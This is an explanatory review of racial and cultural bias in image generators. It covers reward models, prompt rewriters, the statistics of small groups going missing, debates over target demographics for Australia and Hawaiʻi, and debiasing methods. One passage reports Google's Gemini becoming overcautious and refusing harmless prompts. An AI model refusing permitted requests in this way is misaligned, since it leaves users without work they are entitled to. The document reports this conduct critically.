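The generators' own defaults could have caused some of this drift. The researchers had to search for noise that produced people the generators rarely drew, so almost any change to that noise might have brought back a more typical, white face. But when they changed the noise to lower the score, non-white people mostly stayed non-white. That is hard to explain unless the reward models themselves gave white faces higher scores.

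Abdel Magid and colleagues found direct support for this when they had the reward models score sets of pictures that differed mainly in the person's race and gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked white people highest and Asian people lowest, even when the text was negative, such as "dishonest", so the ranking doesn't simply reflect an association between white people and good qualities. Another scorer, VQAScore, did show that kind of association, ranking white people above Black people for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones.

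It isn't clear where these preferences come from. The people who compared the pictures might have preferred white faces, or the generators that made the pictures might have drawn white people better. The experiment changed only the starting noise, not the generator, so it is good evidence of what the reward models score highly, but it can't show how far tuning has shifted any commercial product. Scores for matching a prompt can also encourage flattening, since Alsudais found that they were higher for pictures with traditional attire.

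### What the prompt rewriter adds

DALL-E 3 uses a language model to rewrite prompts. When researchers entered "a family", the model described an East Asian mother, a Caucasian father, and three children who were Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern. Developers can use rewriting to add diversity, but rewriting can also add clichés.

That example comes from Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, the most thorough study of this step. They wrote 280 short English prompts, such as "a living room", covering 14 areas of everyday life from housing to policing. They then paired places with languages that people use there, making 31 pairs in 15 languages. Switzerland, for instance, was paired with German, French and Italian. For each pair, they added the place to every prompt and translated the prompt into the language.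 With the originals, this made 8,960 prompts.

Urman and colleagues sent all of the prompts to three commercial systems: DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 in April 2026. All three return the revised prompt to developers, but people using the ordinary web interfaces don't see it.

The first measure, markedness, is how far naming a place moves the revised prompt away from the revised prompt for the same subject with no place:

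markedness = 1 − cosine similarity of the two revised prompts' embeddings

The markedness score is 0 if naming the place changes nothing. The United States had the lowest scores in all three systems, from 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom, from 0.24 to 0.35. Finnish prompts about Finland had the highest, at up to 0.47, and places in the Middle East and North Africa ranked soon after. So when a prompt named no place, the rewriters' descriptions were closest to those they wrote for the United States. This fits the American default that Seo and colleagues found in pictures.

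The American prompts may have scored lower because they were in English, like the prompts that named no place, but the English prompts for the United Kingdom, Australia and India all scored higher than the American ones. High markedness is not a fault in itself, because a living room in Morocco should differ from one in Ohio.

The second measure, flattening, is whether the rewriter keeps adding the same few words for a place whatever the subject:

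flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

To calculate the flattening score, the researchers listed the words that each rewriter added and scored how distinctive each word was of a place. A word scores high if the rewriter adds it often for that place but rarely for others. Prevalence is the share of a place's added vocabulary that scores above a cut-off, set at the 75th percentile for each system. Spread is the share of prompts that gained at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. For example, a prevalence of 20% and a spread of 90% give a flattening score of 0.55.

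Swedish-language prompts about Finland had the same score in GPT Image. All three Swiss versions scored above 0.48 in every system. For these places, relatively few of the added words were distinctive, but at least one of the top ten appeared in 77 to 96% of prompts. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores.

Urman and colleagues intend a score to be high only when prevalence and spread are both high, but an ordinary average can be high when only one of them is. Switzerland scored high almost entirely because of spread. A geometric mean, which penalises imbalance, would combine 20% and 90% into 0.42 instead of 0.55. The ranking of places therefore depends partly on how the researchers combined prevalence and spread.

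The rewriters added snow, pine and birch to Finnish scenes, even for prompts about politics or advertising. They added pyramids to scenes of Egypt, and cactuses, tacos and mariachi bands to scenes of Mexico. For China, DALL-E 3's most distinctive additions included the names of ethnic groups ("Han", "Uighur", "Hui", "Zhuang", "Manchu" and "Tibetan"), whereas Imagen's included "dragon", "skyscraper" and "noodle". The choice of rewriter could affect which of China's peoples appear, but the study doesn't report how often DALL-E 3 named each group.

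To find out whether the rewriting changes the pictures, Urman and colleagues gave original and revised prompts to two image models without a rewriter, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2 Dev. The revised prompts came from GPT Image's rewriter. Another model described each picture in words, and the researchers calculated flattening from the descriptions. The revised prompts gave higher scores in all eight comparisons:

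| Place | SDXL Lightning, original prompts | SDXL Lightning, revised prompts | FLUX.2 Dev, original prompts | FLUX.2 Dev, revised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| India | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| United Kingdom | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| United States | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

Several of these scores are above 1, which is impossible for an average of two fractions, and the paper doesn't explain why. A score of 0.98 therefore can't be assumed to be near the maximum, and the picture scores can't be compared with the earlier scores for text. The direction of the change is more informative than its size.

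Counts of single words avoid this problem. Descriptions of FLUX.2's British pictures mentioned the Union Jack about 12% of the time with the original prompts and about 40% with the revised ones. For its Australian pictures, mentions of desert rose from zero to 14%. The image model and its settings stayed the same within each comparison, so the revised text must have caused the difference.

India was a partial exception. The image models drew bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts, and the rewriter added other markers, such as marigolds and the Taj Mahal. Removing the rewriter would therefore eliminate only some of these clichés. The same is probably true elsewhere, because in the three commercial systems, an average of only 33 to 46% of the most distinctive features of a place's pictures were also among the most distinctive words in its revised prompts.

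The causal test mainly covers these four English-speaking places and uses only one rewriter, the small language model GPT-5.4 nano. Urman and colleagues also ran a smaller test for Switzerland to separate the effect of rewriting from that of language. Rewriting added features such as lederhosen and fondue, while changing the language mostly affected ordinary things such as billboards and stovetops.

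The study also measures cultural content more than ethnic mix. A Union Jack in the background doesn't show whether the people in front of it are white, Black or Asian. To learn how rewriting prompts affects who appears, researchers could use the same pairs of original and revised prompts, but they would have to count the ethnic groups in the resulting pictures.

Later steps may also reinforce the details a rewriter adds to a prompt. One of DALL-E 3's revised prompts for an Australian politician included a koala. With such a prompt, guidance pushes the picture towards the koala, and a reward model that compares the picture with the revised prompt would probably give it a lower score if the koala were missing.

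## Does showing a marginalised group more often prevent its erasure?

If a developer corrected every distortion described so far, in the captions, guidance, reward model and prompt rewriter, the generator would show each group in a place at its true rate, but most users would still never see the smallest groups. Showing those groups more often makes them visible. However, this doesn't help much if the generator draws them as caricatures, and each extra picture of one group means one fewer picture of the other people who live there.

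### How a fair share can look like absence

The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Estimates of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Australians* (2023) puts the Indigenous population at 983,700 in June 2021, or 3.8% of the country. If a faithful generator draws one person per picture, the chance that a set of n pictures leaves a group out is:

chance of absence = (1 − share)ⁿ

For four pictures this is 0.962⁴, or 86%. For 20 pictures it is 46%. A user would need 78 pictures to have a 95% chance of seeing even one Indigenous person. The result also depends heavily on which part of Australia the prompt names:

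| Place | Indigenous share | Sets of 4 with no Indigenous person | Sets of 20 with no Indigenous person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria | 1.2% | 95% | 79% |
| Australia | 3.8% | 86% | 46% |
| Northern Territory | 30.8% | 23% | under 0.1% |

Showing Indigenous people more often reduces their absence only slowly. If they appeared in 10% of pictures, they would still be missing from 66% of four-picture sets. They would need a share of 16%, about four times their share of the population, to appear in half of those sets. They would need 53% to appear in 95% of the sets, which would make them a majority of the Australians in the pictures.

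A developer could instead reserve one picture in every set for the group. In a set of four, the group would then make up 25% of the pictures. In a set of 26, one picture is almost exactly 3.8%, so the group would always appear without being overrepresented. Presence and proportion therefore conflict mostly in small sets, at least for a group of this size.

### When a low count is erasure

The arithmetic shows how often a group will be missing, but not whether its absence is a harm. In their definition of erasure, Liu and colleagues list six things that an evaluator has to specify. Applied to four pictures of Australians, they could be:

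- the target, or who may be missing: Indigenous Australians
- the object of analysis: the four pictures
- the base knowledge that the pictures should reflect: who lives in Australia today
- the background conditions, meaning patterns that nobody should repeat: a long history of leaving Indigenous people out of the nation's picture of itself
- the alternative: a set that repeats this history less
- the de-emphasis, or how the pictures fall short of the alternative: no Indigenous person appears

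On this definition, a generator that shows every group in proportion to its census share can still erase one, because its pictures are compared with a better set of pictures rather than with the census. A group can also be absent without being erased. For example, a picture of Australia's first federal parliament should show only white men, because the base knowledge contains nobody else.

The definition doesn't settle which history matters, though. Two evaluators who choose different background conditions can reach opposite verdicts on the same pictures.

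The theory of *cultural erasure* comes from media studies, and Qadri and colleagues at Google adapted it to language models. They draw on Tuchman, who equated erasure in the media with the "symbolic annihilation" of a community. The theory holds that when newspapers, films or AI systems omit a community or reduce it to a caricature, audiences come to accept that simplified picture as normal, which affects how they treat the community's members.

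Two experiments show why appearing more often is not enough to prevent a group's erasure. In the first, a language model wrote 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities, and crowdworkers marked the themes in each. Descriptions of African cities mentioned the economy more often than descriptions of cities on any other continent, and mentioned culture less often than descriptions of cities in Europe or the Americas. In the second, which tested travel recommendations, South Asian cities came up mainly when the user was interested in spirituality. More recommendations of that kind would make South Asia appear more often, but still mainly as a spiritual destination.

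These findings are about what a model writes. The claim that such text changes how people treat a community is inferred from older media, and the experiments didn't test it.

### What people notice when they look for themselves

For *I don't see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024) interviewed 14 Stable Diffusion users from 12 countries. Each participant looked at 50 pictures for each of two prompts, such as "person from Bangladesh" and "woman from Bangladesh", and ranked 20 of them by how well they matched expectations. The pictures came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, so the interviews are better evidence of how people react than of what current models produce.

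A Canadian man of Asian descent found nobody he identified with in either set of pictures, and was sad to see his country's diversity "completely erased". About a fifth of Canadians have Asian origins, so a generator that matched the population would almost never produce 50 pictures without anyone of Asian descent. If the pictures he saw really included nobody of Asian descent, matching the population would have solved his problem.

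Showing groups in proportion to their share of the population might not have helped a woman from an Indigenous community in Bangladesh, who saw no one like herself in the generated images. "We're small but we're there", she told the interviewers. Bangladesh's 2022 census put ethnic minorities at about 1% of the population. A generator that matched that share would leave them all out of about 60% of sets of 50 images, and her own community would be missing even more often.

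An Indian man from a city accepted that the pictures would be mostly rural, because most Indians live in the countryside, but he had still expected to see people like himself in one or two of them. Roughly a third of Indians live in towns and cities, so a proportional set would have included about 17 such pictures.

These remarks show that absence can hurt, and that people notice it even when they know their group is small. They come from only one or two people per country, so they can't show how common the feeling is. The researchers also didn't show anyone a set with a larger share of their group, so it is unknown whether two pictures would have satisfied the Indian man or the Bangladeshi woman.

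Sometimes the generator can't draw the group accurately. In a workshop for *Back to the Communities*, by Kiden and colleagues, a participant from Myanmar described trying "almost every AI platform" to get pictures of Rohingya culture. Even with explicit prompts, the results had the wrong faces and objects. Doubling the share of Rohingya people in such a system's pictures of Myanmar would double the number of inaccurate pictures of them.

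It is also hard to know in advance which groups have this problem. Which cultures are most prone to erasure or distortion is an open question, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on how training shapes AI models.

### Match the population

Mucher and colleagues used the US census as the standard in their audit of American places. The census figures are public, so anyone can check the pictures against them. The same rule applies to every group, so nobody has to rank groups by how much they have suffered. If the pictures match the census, a viewer who sees enough of them also gets an accurate idea of who lives there.

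People sometimes argue that pictures should represent a culture as a whole rather than a minority within it. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, held workshops with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India. The participants proposed prompts about their own cultures, judged the resulting pictures individually, and then discussed them in sessions of about four hours. In Pakistan, participants discussed pictures in which the women wore traditional clothes. One participant defended them, arguing that pictures have to "represent the culture as opposed to a small minority of women".

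That is an argument for showing the typical case every time, which would leave the minority with no pictures. Another participant answered that one picture in four could show a woman from "a modern society". Matching the pictures to the population could give such women a larger or smaller share, depending on how many Pakistani women dress each way.

The main problem with matching the population is that a group like Indigenous Australians doesn't appear in 86% of small sets. A lesser problem is that the population figure can be uncertain. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Estimates and projections, Australian Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander population* (2025) projects about 1.18 million Indigenous people by 2031, but 1.61 million if more people come to identify as Indigenous.

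A defender can answer that either figure is a far better guide than a generator's default, and that users who want to see the whole population should look at more than four pictures. That answer is sound for an archive or a textbook series, but it does little for someone who wants one picture and takes the first one offered.

### Show groups equally

Some people who build and test image generators aim to show groups in equal shares. AlDahoul and colleagues retrained Stable Diffusion XL to equalise the shares of racial groups. Qadri and colleagues mention a measure from Lahoti and colleagues (2023) that compares how often the most and least common identities appear. A generator scores best when it shows every identity equally often.

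Showing each group equally often makes small sets of images more useful. If a place has four groups, four pictures can show all of them, and larger groups don't get more attention. An author who wants ideas for the characters in a children's book may well prefer this to a sample that matches the population.

If an image generator shows every group equally often, each group's share depends entirely on how someone divides the population. *Native Hawaiian Population in Hawaii* (Akamine and Vila, 2026) lists the state's 25 largest racial groups at the 2020 census. With equal shares, 4% of the pictures would show Fijians and 4% would show white people, although 372 residents reported being only Fijian and 333,261 only white. Merging the Pacific groups would avoid this result, but Fijians, Samoans and Native Hawaiians would then have to split one group's share.

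Supporters could reply that every audit has to choose categories, and that a developer can publish the list of categories and adapt it to the purpose. Publishing the list makes the choice visible, but whoever writes it still determines the shares.

### Show the marginalised group more

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga describe a normic idea of diversity, under which history and power can justify departing from population shares. Hawaiʻi's history is a strong argument for it. *Hawai'i is not the multicultural paradise some say it is* (Altemus-Williams and Hobro, 2021) cites an estimate of 683,000 Native Hawaiians when Captain Cook arrived in 1778. Europeans brought diseases and plantations, the Native Hawaiian population fell sharply, and in 1893 American planters and the US military overthrew the kingdom. At the 2020 census, 317,497 people in Hawaiʻi identified as at least partly Native Hawaiian.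 Matching a generator's images to today's population would mean treating the outcome of that history as a neutral standard.

Some institutions already give an Indigenous people special prominence. The Hawai‘i Tourism Authority's brand guidelines (2023) make support for Native Hawaiian culture and community one of their "pillars", and also mention "the diversity we celebrate". The guidelines concern culture rather than the number of faces in a picture, but the reasoning is similar.

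Showing a marginalised group more often can make it more visible but also spread caricatures of it. In the earlier study of exoticism, adding "Indigenous" to prompts for Americans and Australians made Stable Diffusion draw people in traditional headgear whatever they were doing.

A group can also be marginalised in a country but dominant in part of it. A participant from Kashmir in the South Asian workshops said that efforts to show diversity elsewhere include Muslims, who are the majority where she lives. For a prompt about a Kashmiri woman, she wanted to see women in hijabs, Muslim women without them, and women who weren't Muslim. A rule that added Muslims to every set of pictures of India could make pictures of Kashmir less diverse.

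Showing one group more often means showing others less often, and how much less depends on the size of the increase. If Indigenous Australians went from 3.8% to 10% of the pictures, and every other group shrank in proportion, a group with a 1% share would fall to 0.94%, which nobody would notice. If Indigenous Australians went to 53%, that group's share would fall by about half. Viewers would probably also get a mistaken idea of the population, since six pictures were enough to shift people's estimates in experiments by AlDahoul and colleagues.

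So supporters can fairly reply that a moderate increase takes very little away from other groups. But it helps the marginalised group less than they might hope, because a group shown in 10% of images is still missing from two-thirds of small sets.

### Let the depicted communities decide

Qadri and colleagues argue that no objective standard can determine what should appear when someone asks for "Pakistani" people, and that AI researchers and anonymous raters currently decide. They want communities to help design the evaluations. A participant in the workshops by Kiden and colleagues took a similar view of heritage, saying "it's better to go back to the communities".

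Local knowledge can catch errors that others miss. Kiden and colleagues made 312 pictures of eight countries with Google's Gemini, and about three people from each country rated them. Some of the Swiss pictures showed Bavarian lederhosen. The only German-speaking Swiss rater marked these down, while the French-speaking Swiss raters didn't notice the error.

But members of a community often disagree. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if raters agree perfectly and 0 if they agree no more than by chance. Averaged over all questions, it was 0.53 for Pakistan, 0.01 for South Korea and −0.06 for Nigeria. The Pakistani raters were all women of similar age, so their agreement may reflect their similarity more than a consensus in Pakistan. All these figures are rough because there were so few raters.

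Communities also differ in what they find demeaning. The Swiss raters found stereotypes in every picture of their country but called none demeaning, since the pictures resembled the idealised image that Switzerland uses to attract tourists. The Ugandan raters called 60% of the pictures of Uganda demeaning, and one feared that such pictures would keep tourists away.

Someone also has to speak for the community, and people may disagree about how to depict it. A Pakistani workshop participant predicted that officials and ambassadors would want flattering pictures, whereas the participants wanted the pictures to include stray cats and electricity poles. Qadri and colleagues would answer that such disagreements are worth discussing openly, and that discussion helped participants work out what they wanted. They concede that these discussions take time and don't scale easily.

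Native Hawaiians can decide how pictures should show them, but that doesn't settle how often pictures of Hawaiʻi should show Filipinos, who live there too. A community might also want fewer pictures of itself. One of Kiden and colleagues' participants suggested that generators should refuse to depict a small community that doesn't want AI companies to use its information.

### Four ways to picture Hawaiʻi

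The table compares Hawaiʻi's population with three hypothetical sets of 100 pictures of "a person from Hawaiʻi". The population shares come from the Hawaii State Data Center's *Hawaii Population Characteristics 2025* (2026). The last column doubles the share of people who are only Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander.

| Census category | Population | Only Native Hawaiians | Equal shares | Pacific share doubled |
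|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian alone | 36.7% | 0 | about 17 | 32 |
| White alone | 25.3% | 0 | about 17 | 22 |
| Two or more races | 24.6% | about 70 | about 17 | 22 |
| Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander alone | 10.9% | about 30 | about 17 | 22 |
| Black alone | 2.0% | 0 | about 17 | 2 |
| American Indian and Alaska Native alone | 0.5% | 0 | about 17 | 0 |
| Total variation distance from the population | 0 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.11 |

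Akamine and Vila report that 70% of Native Hawaiians in the state also identify with another race, so the set with only Native Hawaiians is mostly multiracial. That set shows the Indigenous people but leaves out the 78% of residents who aren't Native Hawaiian.

Some of those residents are marginalised themselves. Altemus-Williams and Hobro photographed a former teacher from the Micronesian island of Kosrae whose cousins had told him to hide where he was from at job interviews. They also report that more than half of Hawaiʻi's Marshallese people live in poverty. The Marshallese are 0.7% of the population, so a generator that matched the population would still leave them out of 97% of four-picture sets. If small numbers and mistreatment justify extra pictures, they have a claim as well.

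Pictures that match the population have a different weakness, because how often they include Native Hawaiians depends on who counts as one. People who are only Native Hawaiian make up 6.5% of residents and would be missing from 76% of four-picture sets. Including people of mixed descent raises the group's share of residents to 21.8% and lowers the share of sets without them to 37%.

Viewers may not recognise Native Hawaiians in generated images, however. One of the people in the *National Geographic* portraits is a professor of Native Hawaiian, Chinese and English descent, and a viewer couldn't identify that ancestry from a generated face. A "Pacific Islander" label wouldn't be specific enough either. The State of Hawaii counted 157,445 residents who belonged only to that census category in 2020, and roughly 40% of them weren't solely Native Hawaiian. A set of images could therefore include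 the right number of Native Hawaiians and still appear to show a place with no Indigenous people.

Showing a cheerful mix of faces is also an old way of promoting Hawaiʻi. Altemus-Williams and Hobro describe how scholars and tourism promoters presented the islands as a "racial utopia", which hid the dispossession of Native Hawaiians and the divisions that plantation owners created among their workers. Liu and colleagues' definition can count a set of images that matches census shares exactly as erasure if the background condition is this utopian image. But if the condition is the mistreatment of Filipino and Micronesian migrants, the set showing only Native Hawaiians counts as erasure instead.

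Doubling the Pacific share is a reasonable compromise for a small set, since it changes only 11 pictures in 100. Place names can also show whose land it is. In its guidelines, the Hawai‘i Tourism Authority (2026) asks people to use Hawaiian place names before English nicknames. A generator could put Hawaiian names on street signs without changing the people in the picture.

### A lesson, an advert and a street

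An image for a history lesson should match the population of the place at the date it shows. Nearly everyone in a picture of Hawaiʻi in early 1778 should be Native Hawaiian. A picture of a sugar plantation there a century later should also include workers from China and Portugal. Today's census would give the wrong mix for both pictures, and so would a fixed rule about diversity, such as the one that led Google's Gemini to draw racially diverse Nazi soldiers.

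A tourism advert doesn't have to match the makeup of the population, and showing more Native Hawaiians in one could make matters worse. In *Ask the kumu*, a study of Native Hawaiian views of promotional images, Parker notes that tourism organisations often use native cultures to make a destination seem different or authentic. A campaign could show a hula dancer on every page and never show a Native Hawaiian doctor. The community's say over how it is shown matters more here than how often it appears. For example, the Hawai‘i Tourism Authority wrote its *Maʻemaʻe Toolkit*, a guide to portraying the islands accurately, in partnership with the Native Hawaiian Hospitality Association.

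Statewide figures are too coarse for a street scene. Native Hawaiians, including those of mixed descent, are 92% of residents in one census tract in Nānākuli, on Oʻahu's west coast, but 3% in the tract around Waikīkī's International Market Place. Even the local figure is a poor guide to who is on the street in Waikīkī, because many of the people there are tourists. A crowd is more likely than a portrait to include a Native Hawaiian. If 30 residents are drawn at random from the whole state, the chance that none is Native Hawaiian is well under 1%, so matching the population is usually enough to include the group.

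The number of pictures matters less than how many of them each person sees. A library of 1,000 pictures that matched Australia's population would include about 38 Indigenous people, and anyone who browsed it would see some of them. If each picture went to a different user instead, about 962 of the 1,000 users would see none. Raising the share to 20% would still leave 800 users without one. Someone who needs a single picture of an Indigenous Australian has to ask for it, and then it matters whether the generator draws the person in a brick house or a hut.

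## Can the images be made to reflect the population?

Few users specify who should appear in a picture, so companies have tried to vary the people automatically. Researchers have since developed methods that aim to depict groups of people in specified proportions, by changing either the prompt or the model.

### Diversity that users didn't request

In July 2022, OpenAI changed its generator DALL-E 2 so that pictures of people would better reflect the diversity of the world's population. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the technique worked "at the system level" whenever a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without giving a race or gender. Users soon concluded that the system was adding words to their prompts, because when they asked for a person holding a sign without specifying its text, the sign sometimes read "black" or "female".

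OpenAI reported that users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after it applied its technique. That could mean a rise from 1% to 12% of users or from 8% to 96%. Matching the world's population is also a poor target for prompts that name a place. "A firefighter in Iceland" gives no race or gender, so the technique would presumably apply and make Iceland's firefighters look like a sample of the whole world.

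In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from drawing people, about three weeks after adding image generation. The app had put people of colour in historical settings where they didn't belong, according to AP's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) apologised on Google's behalf for images that were "inaccurate or even offensive".

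Michigan Public (2024) reports that Google wanted users who asked for football players, or for someone walking a dog, to see a range of people. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes Raghavan as saying that Google's efforts "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless prompts. Google promised better launch procedures and more testing.

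A prompt that names a place falls between the two cases in Google's explanation. "A person from Nigeria" calls for a range of Nigerians, which a rule that only switches diversity on or off can't provide.

Google's later models draw people again, and at least one has the opposite fault. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew almost only white people in Balestri's audit.

Prompt rewriting has become routine. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* shows that in spring 2024, DALL-E 3 expanded even "generate a banana" into a detailed description of the fruit and its background. If a rewriter has to show all its diversity within a single picture, the result can be odd. DALL-E 3, for example, produced a family of five people from five ethnic groups.

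### What a general instruction costs

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how much historical accuracy image generators lose when a prompt asks for diversity. Their test, DoFaiR, has 756 cases, 600 of them about race. Each case names a historical event, a role in it, the groups that took part and the dominant group. They used GPT-4o to propose the events and work out the answers from Wikipedia passages. Two people checked a sample and found about 93% of the answers correct.

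The researchers asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 for pictures of the people in each role, with and without a phrase about diversity. Software sorted the faces into seven racial categories, and the researchers checked whether each category was correctly present or absent in the picture. The table converts DALL-E 3's average scores for race into numbers of categories.

| Added to the prompt | Categories correct, out of 7 | Extra categories per picture |
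|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| A request for diverse racial groups | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| A statement that people of any race can hold the role | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| The request, plus facts from Wikipedia | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| The statement, plus facts from Wikipedia | 4.9 | 1.0 |

Both phrases made the pictures less accurate, but DALL-E 3 often showed the wrong groups even without them. OpenAI's prompt rewriter might have contributed to these errors, although Stable Diffusion 2, which has no rewriter, scored about the same.

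In the paper's headline result, the phrases increased excess diversity by 182%. This figure is an average across race and gender, and one of DALL-E 3's gender rows is identical to a row for Stable Diffusion on all four measures, which looks like a copying error. For race alone, the increase was 50 to 63%.

In the last two rows, a language model reads Wikipedia passages about who took part and adds the relevant facts to the prompt. Adding these facts more than made up for the lost accuracy. However, Wan and colleagues searched Wikipedia in the same way to produce the correct answers, so the test favours this method. The test also checks only which groups appear and which is the most common, so a picture of a crowd could get full marks and still show the groups in the wrong proportions.

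### A survey and a random number

In *Ensuring Appropriate Representation in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Medical Imagery*, O'Malley, Veenhuizen and Ahmed (2024) tried to make generated images exactly match the proportions of skin tones in a 2012 survey of Americans. Medical textbooks show too little dark skin, which can delay diagnosis for dark-skinned patients, and the researchers wanted to know whether image generators had the same fault.

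The researchers asked DALL-E 3 and Midjourney for 100 photographs each of psoriasis, a skin disease. They also built a custom version of ChatGPT that drew a random number from 1 to 100 before each picture and looked it up in a table based on the survey. For example, a number up to 22 meant the lightest of ten skin tones, and 93 to 97 meant the third darkest. ChatGPT then passed the matching description to DALL-E 3. Three researchers rated the skin tone in every picture, and the study used the median rating.

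| Skin tone | US survey | DALL-E 3 | Midjourney | DALL-E 3 with random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lightest tones | 46% | 85% | 99% | 59% |
| Next three tones | 34% | 14% | 1% | 30% |
| Five darkest tones | 21% | 1% | 0% | 11% |
| Total variation distance from the survey, over all ten tones | | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.19 |

O'Malley and colleagues report that the custom version showed no significant difference from the US population (P = .04), using a significance threshold of .01. At the more common .05, which they used to check whether their sample was large enough, the difference would be significant. The stricter threshold made their test easier to pass because they hoped to find no difference, whereas it normally guards against reporting a difference that isn't real.

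The random numbers clearly helped. Still, a perfectly faithful generator would average a distance of about 0.11 in sets of 100, and the custom version showed only about half as many people with the darker tones as it should have. Either the random numbers happened to produce too many people with light skin, or DALL-E 3 drew some people lighter than the description specified.

### A target that the user declares

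The custom ChatGPT had instructions not to tell users about its table. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) let the user choose the target mix instead. A user can ask for equal shares, the actual shares in a country or the world, or any other mix. If the target requires statistics, a language model looks them up and records its sources and its confidence in them.

One target for "a doctor" was 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. The system writes a separate prompt for each group, such as "a doctor who is Asian", and divides the pictures among the prompts in those proportions. For a set of 100, the four prompts would produce 55, 20, 6 and 19 pictures.

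Nizam and Davis tested this on 30 occupations and six other descriptions, such as "a smiling person". In pictures of high-status occupations from Realistic Vision, a version of Stable Diffusion, the two darkest of six skin types rose from under 2% to 30% when the target was equal shares. To score each set, the researchers grouped the skin types into light, medium and dark, and added up the squared differences from the target:

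alignment error = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the share of skin-tone group i in the pictures, and qᵢ is its target share. Across the 30 occupations, the average error fell from 0.129 to 0.030, and it also fell in the three other generators tested.

The system's prompts for occupations use race labels because official statistics do, but the researchers measured skin tone in the images because they don't think race can be read reliably from a face. Equal numbers of White, Asian and Black people won't necessarily give equal thirds of light, medium and dark skin, so a low error doesn't show that the racial target was met. A generator that exactly matched the racial shares in the doctors' target above could get a poor score.

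Dividing up the pictures still worked much better than a general instruction. EntiGen, an earlier method based on the kind of statement in the third row of the DoFaiR table, gave dark skin to 78% of people in high-status occupations and 93% of those in low-status ones, although the target was a third. Nizam and Davis suggest this happened because captions often mention dark skin but rarely light skin, so the words "dark skin" change a picture much more than "light skin" does.

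### Twelve versions of one model

Other methods change the model, so the prompt doesn't need a group label. AlDahoul and colleagues made 12 sets of additional weights for Stable Diffusion XL, one for each combination of six races and two genders. To make the set for Indian women, they had the model draw Indian women in 21 occupations, then trained it on those pictures with captions that mentioned the occupation but not the race or gender. With these weights, the model draws an Indian woman unless the prompt specifies someone else.

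The full system, SDXL-Inc, chooses one of the 12 sets at random for each picture, with odds that match the user's target. In a test with equal odds, each race should have appeared in about 17% of the pictures. In 10,000 pictures of accountants, the white share fell from 81% to 17%, and the total variation distance from equal shares fell from 0.64 to 0.13. Most of the remaining distance came from two groups, as the classifier labelled 28% of the accountants Middle Eastern and only 6% Latino. The classifier is least accurate on these groups, so some of this may be labelling error.

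The method's success also depends on the rest of the prompt. The classifier recognised the intended race in 87% of pictures of a person with the Eiffel Tower in the background, but in only 60% of pictures of a person with green hair and glasses.

### Groups that overlap

SDXL-Inc needs separate weights for every combination of traits. *Multi-group proportional representation* (MPR) instead looks for the combination that is furthest from its target. Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, define it as:

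MPR = the largest value, over all questions c, of |average of c in the generated pictures − average of c in the reference pictures|

A question c can be as simple as "is this a woman?", with 1 for yes and 0 for no, or it can combine several traits. Suppose a town's population is half Indigenous and half women, with 25% in each of the four combinations, and a generator produces these 100 pictures:

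| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 5 | 45 |
| Not Indigenous | 45 | 5 |

Half of the people are Indigenous and half are women, so questions about one trait at a time find no fault. But the question "is this an Indigenous man or a non-Indigenous woman?" gets a yes for 90% of the pictures and only 50% of the town. The MPR is therefore 0.4. (Jung and colleagues score the answers as +1 and −1 in this kind of test, which doubles the result to 0.8.)

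When there are many traits, a set of pictures is too small to check every combination. Jung and colleagues mention 27 traits that would define more than 7 billion groups. An auditor can instead check combinations of two or three traits at a time.

The reference pictures can also be chosen to match the prompt. One of the paper's prompts is for a programmer of ENIAC, an American computer from the 1940s whose original programmers were six women. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew mostly men. A method that balances men and women cut the MPR from 0.40 to 0.03 when the reference was an equal split, but the MPR was still 0.32 when the reference was the top 100 results from Google Images.

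Those search results aren't an ideal standard either. If they had shown only women, a balanced set would have scored at least 0.5. For a prompt such as "a person from Australia", a reference made from search results could also reintroduce the web's skew.

Jung and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion to lower its MPR. The training keeps earlier questions in memory, because otherwise the model might improve on race but lose its progress on gender. For a handful of occupations, the average score over gender, age and race fell from 1.89 to 0.25, and the pictures matched their prompts nearly as well as before. A method that corrected only gender still scored 1.32. (The scores here are on a different scale from the example's.)

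### A reward for a varied batch

A reward model normally scores one picture at a time, but no single portrait can show five groups. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewards a whole batch of pictures. Software scores every picture for how clearly it shows each group. The batch's reward for a group is the highest score any of its pictures gets for that group, and the total reward is the sum across groups. Adding a picture of a missing group therefore raises the total a lot, but repeating a group already shown adds almost nothing.

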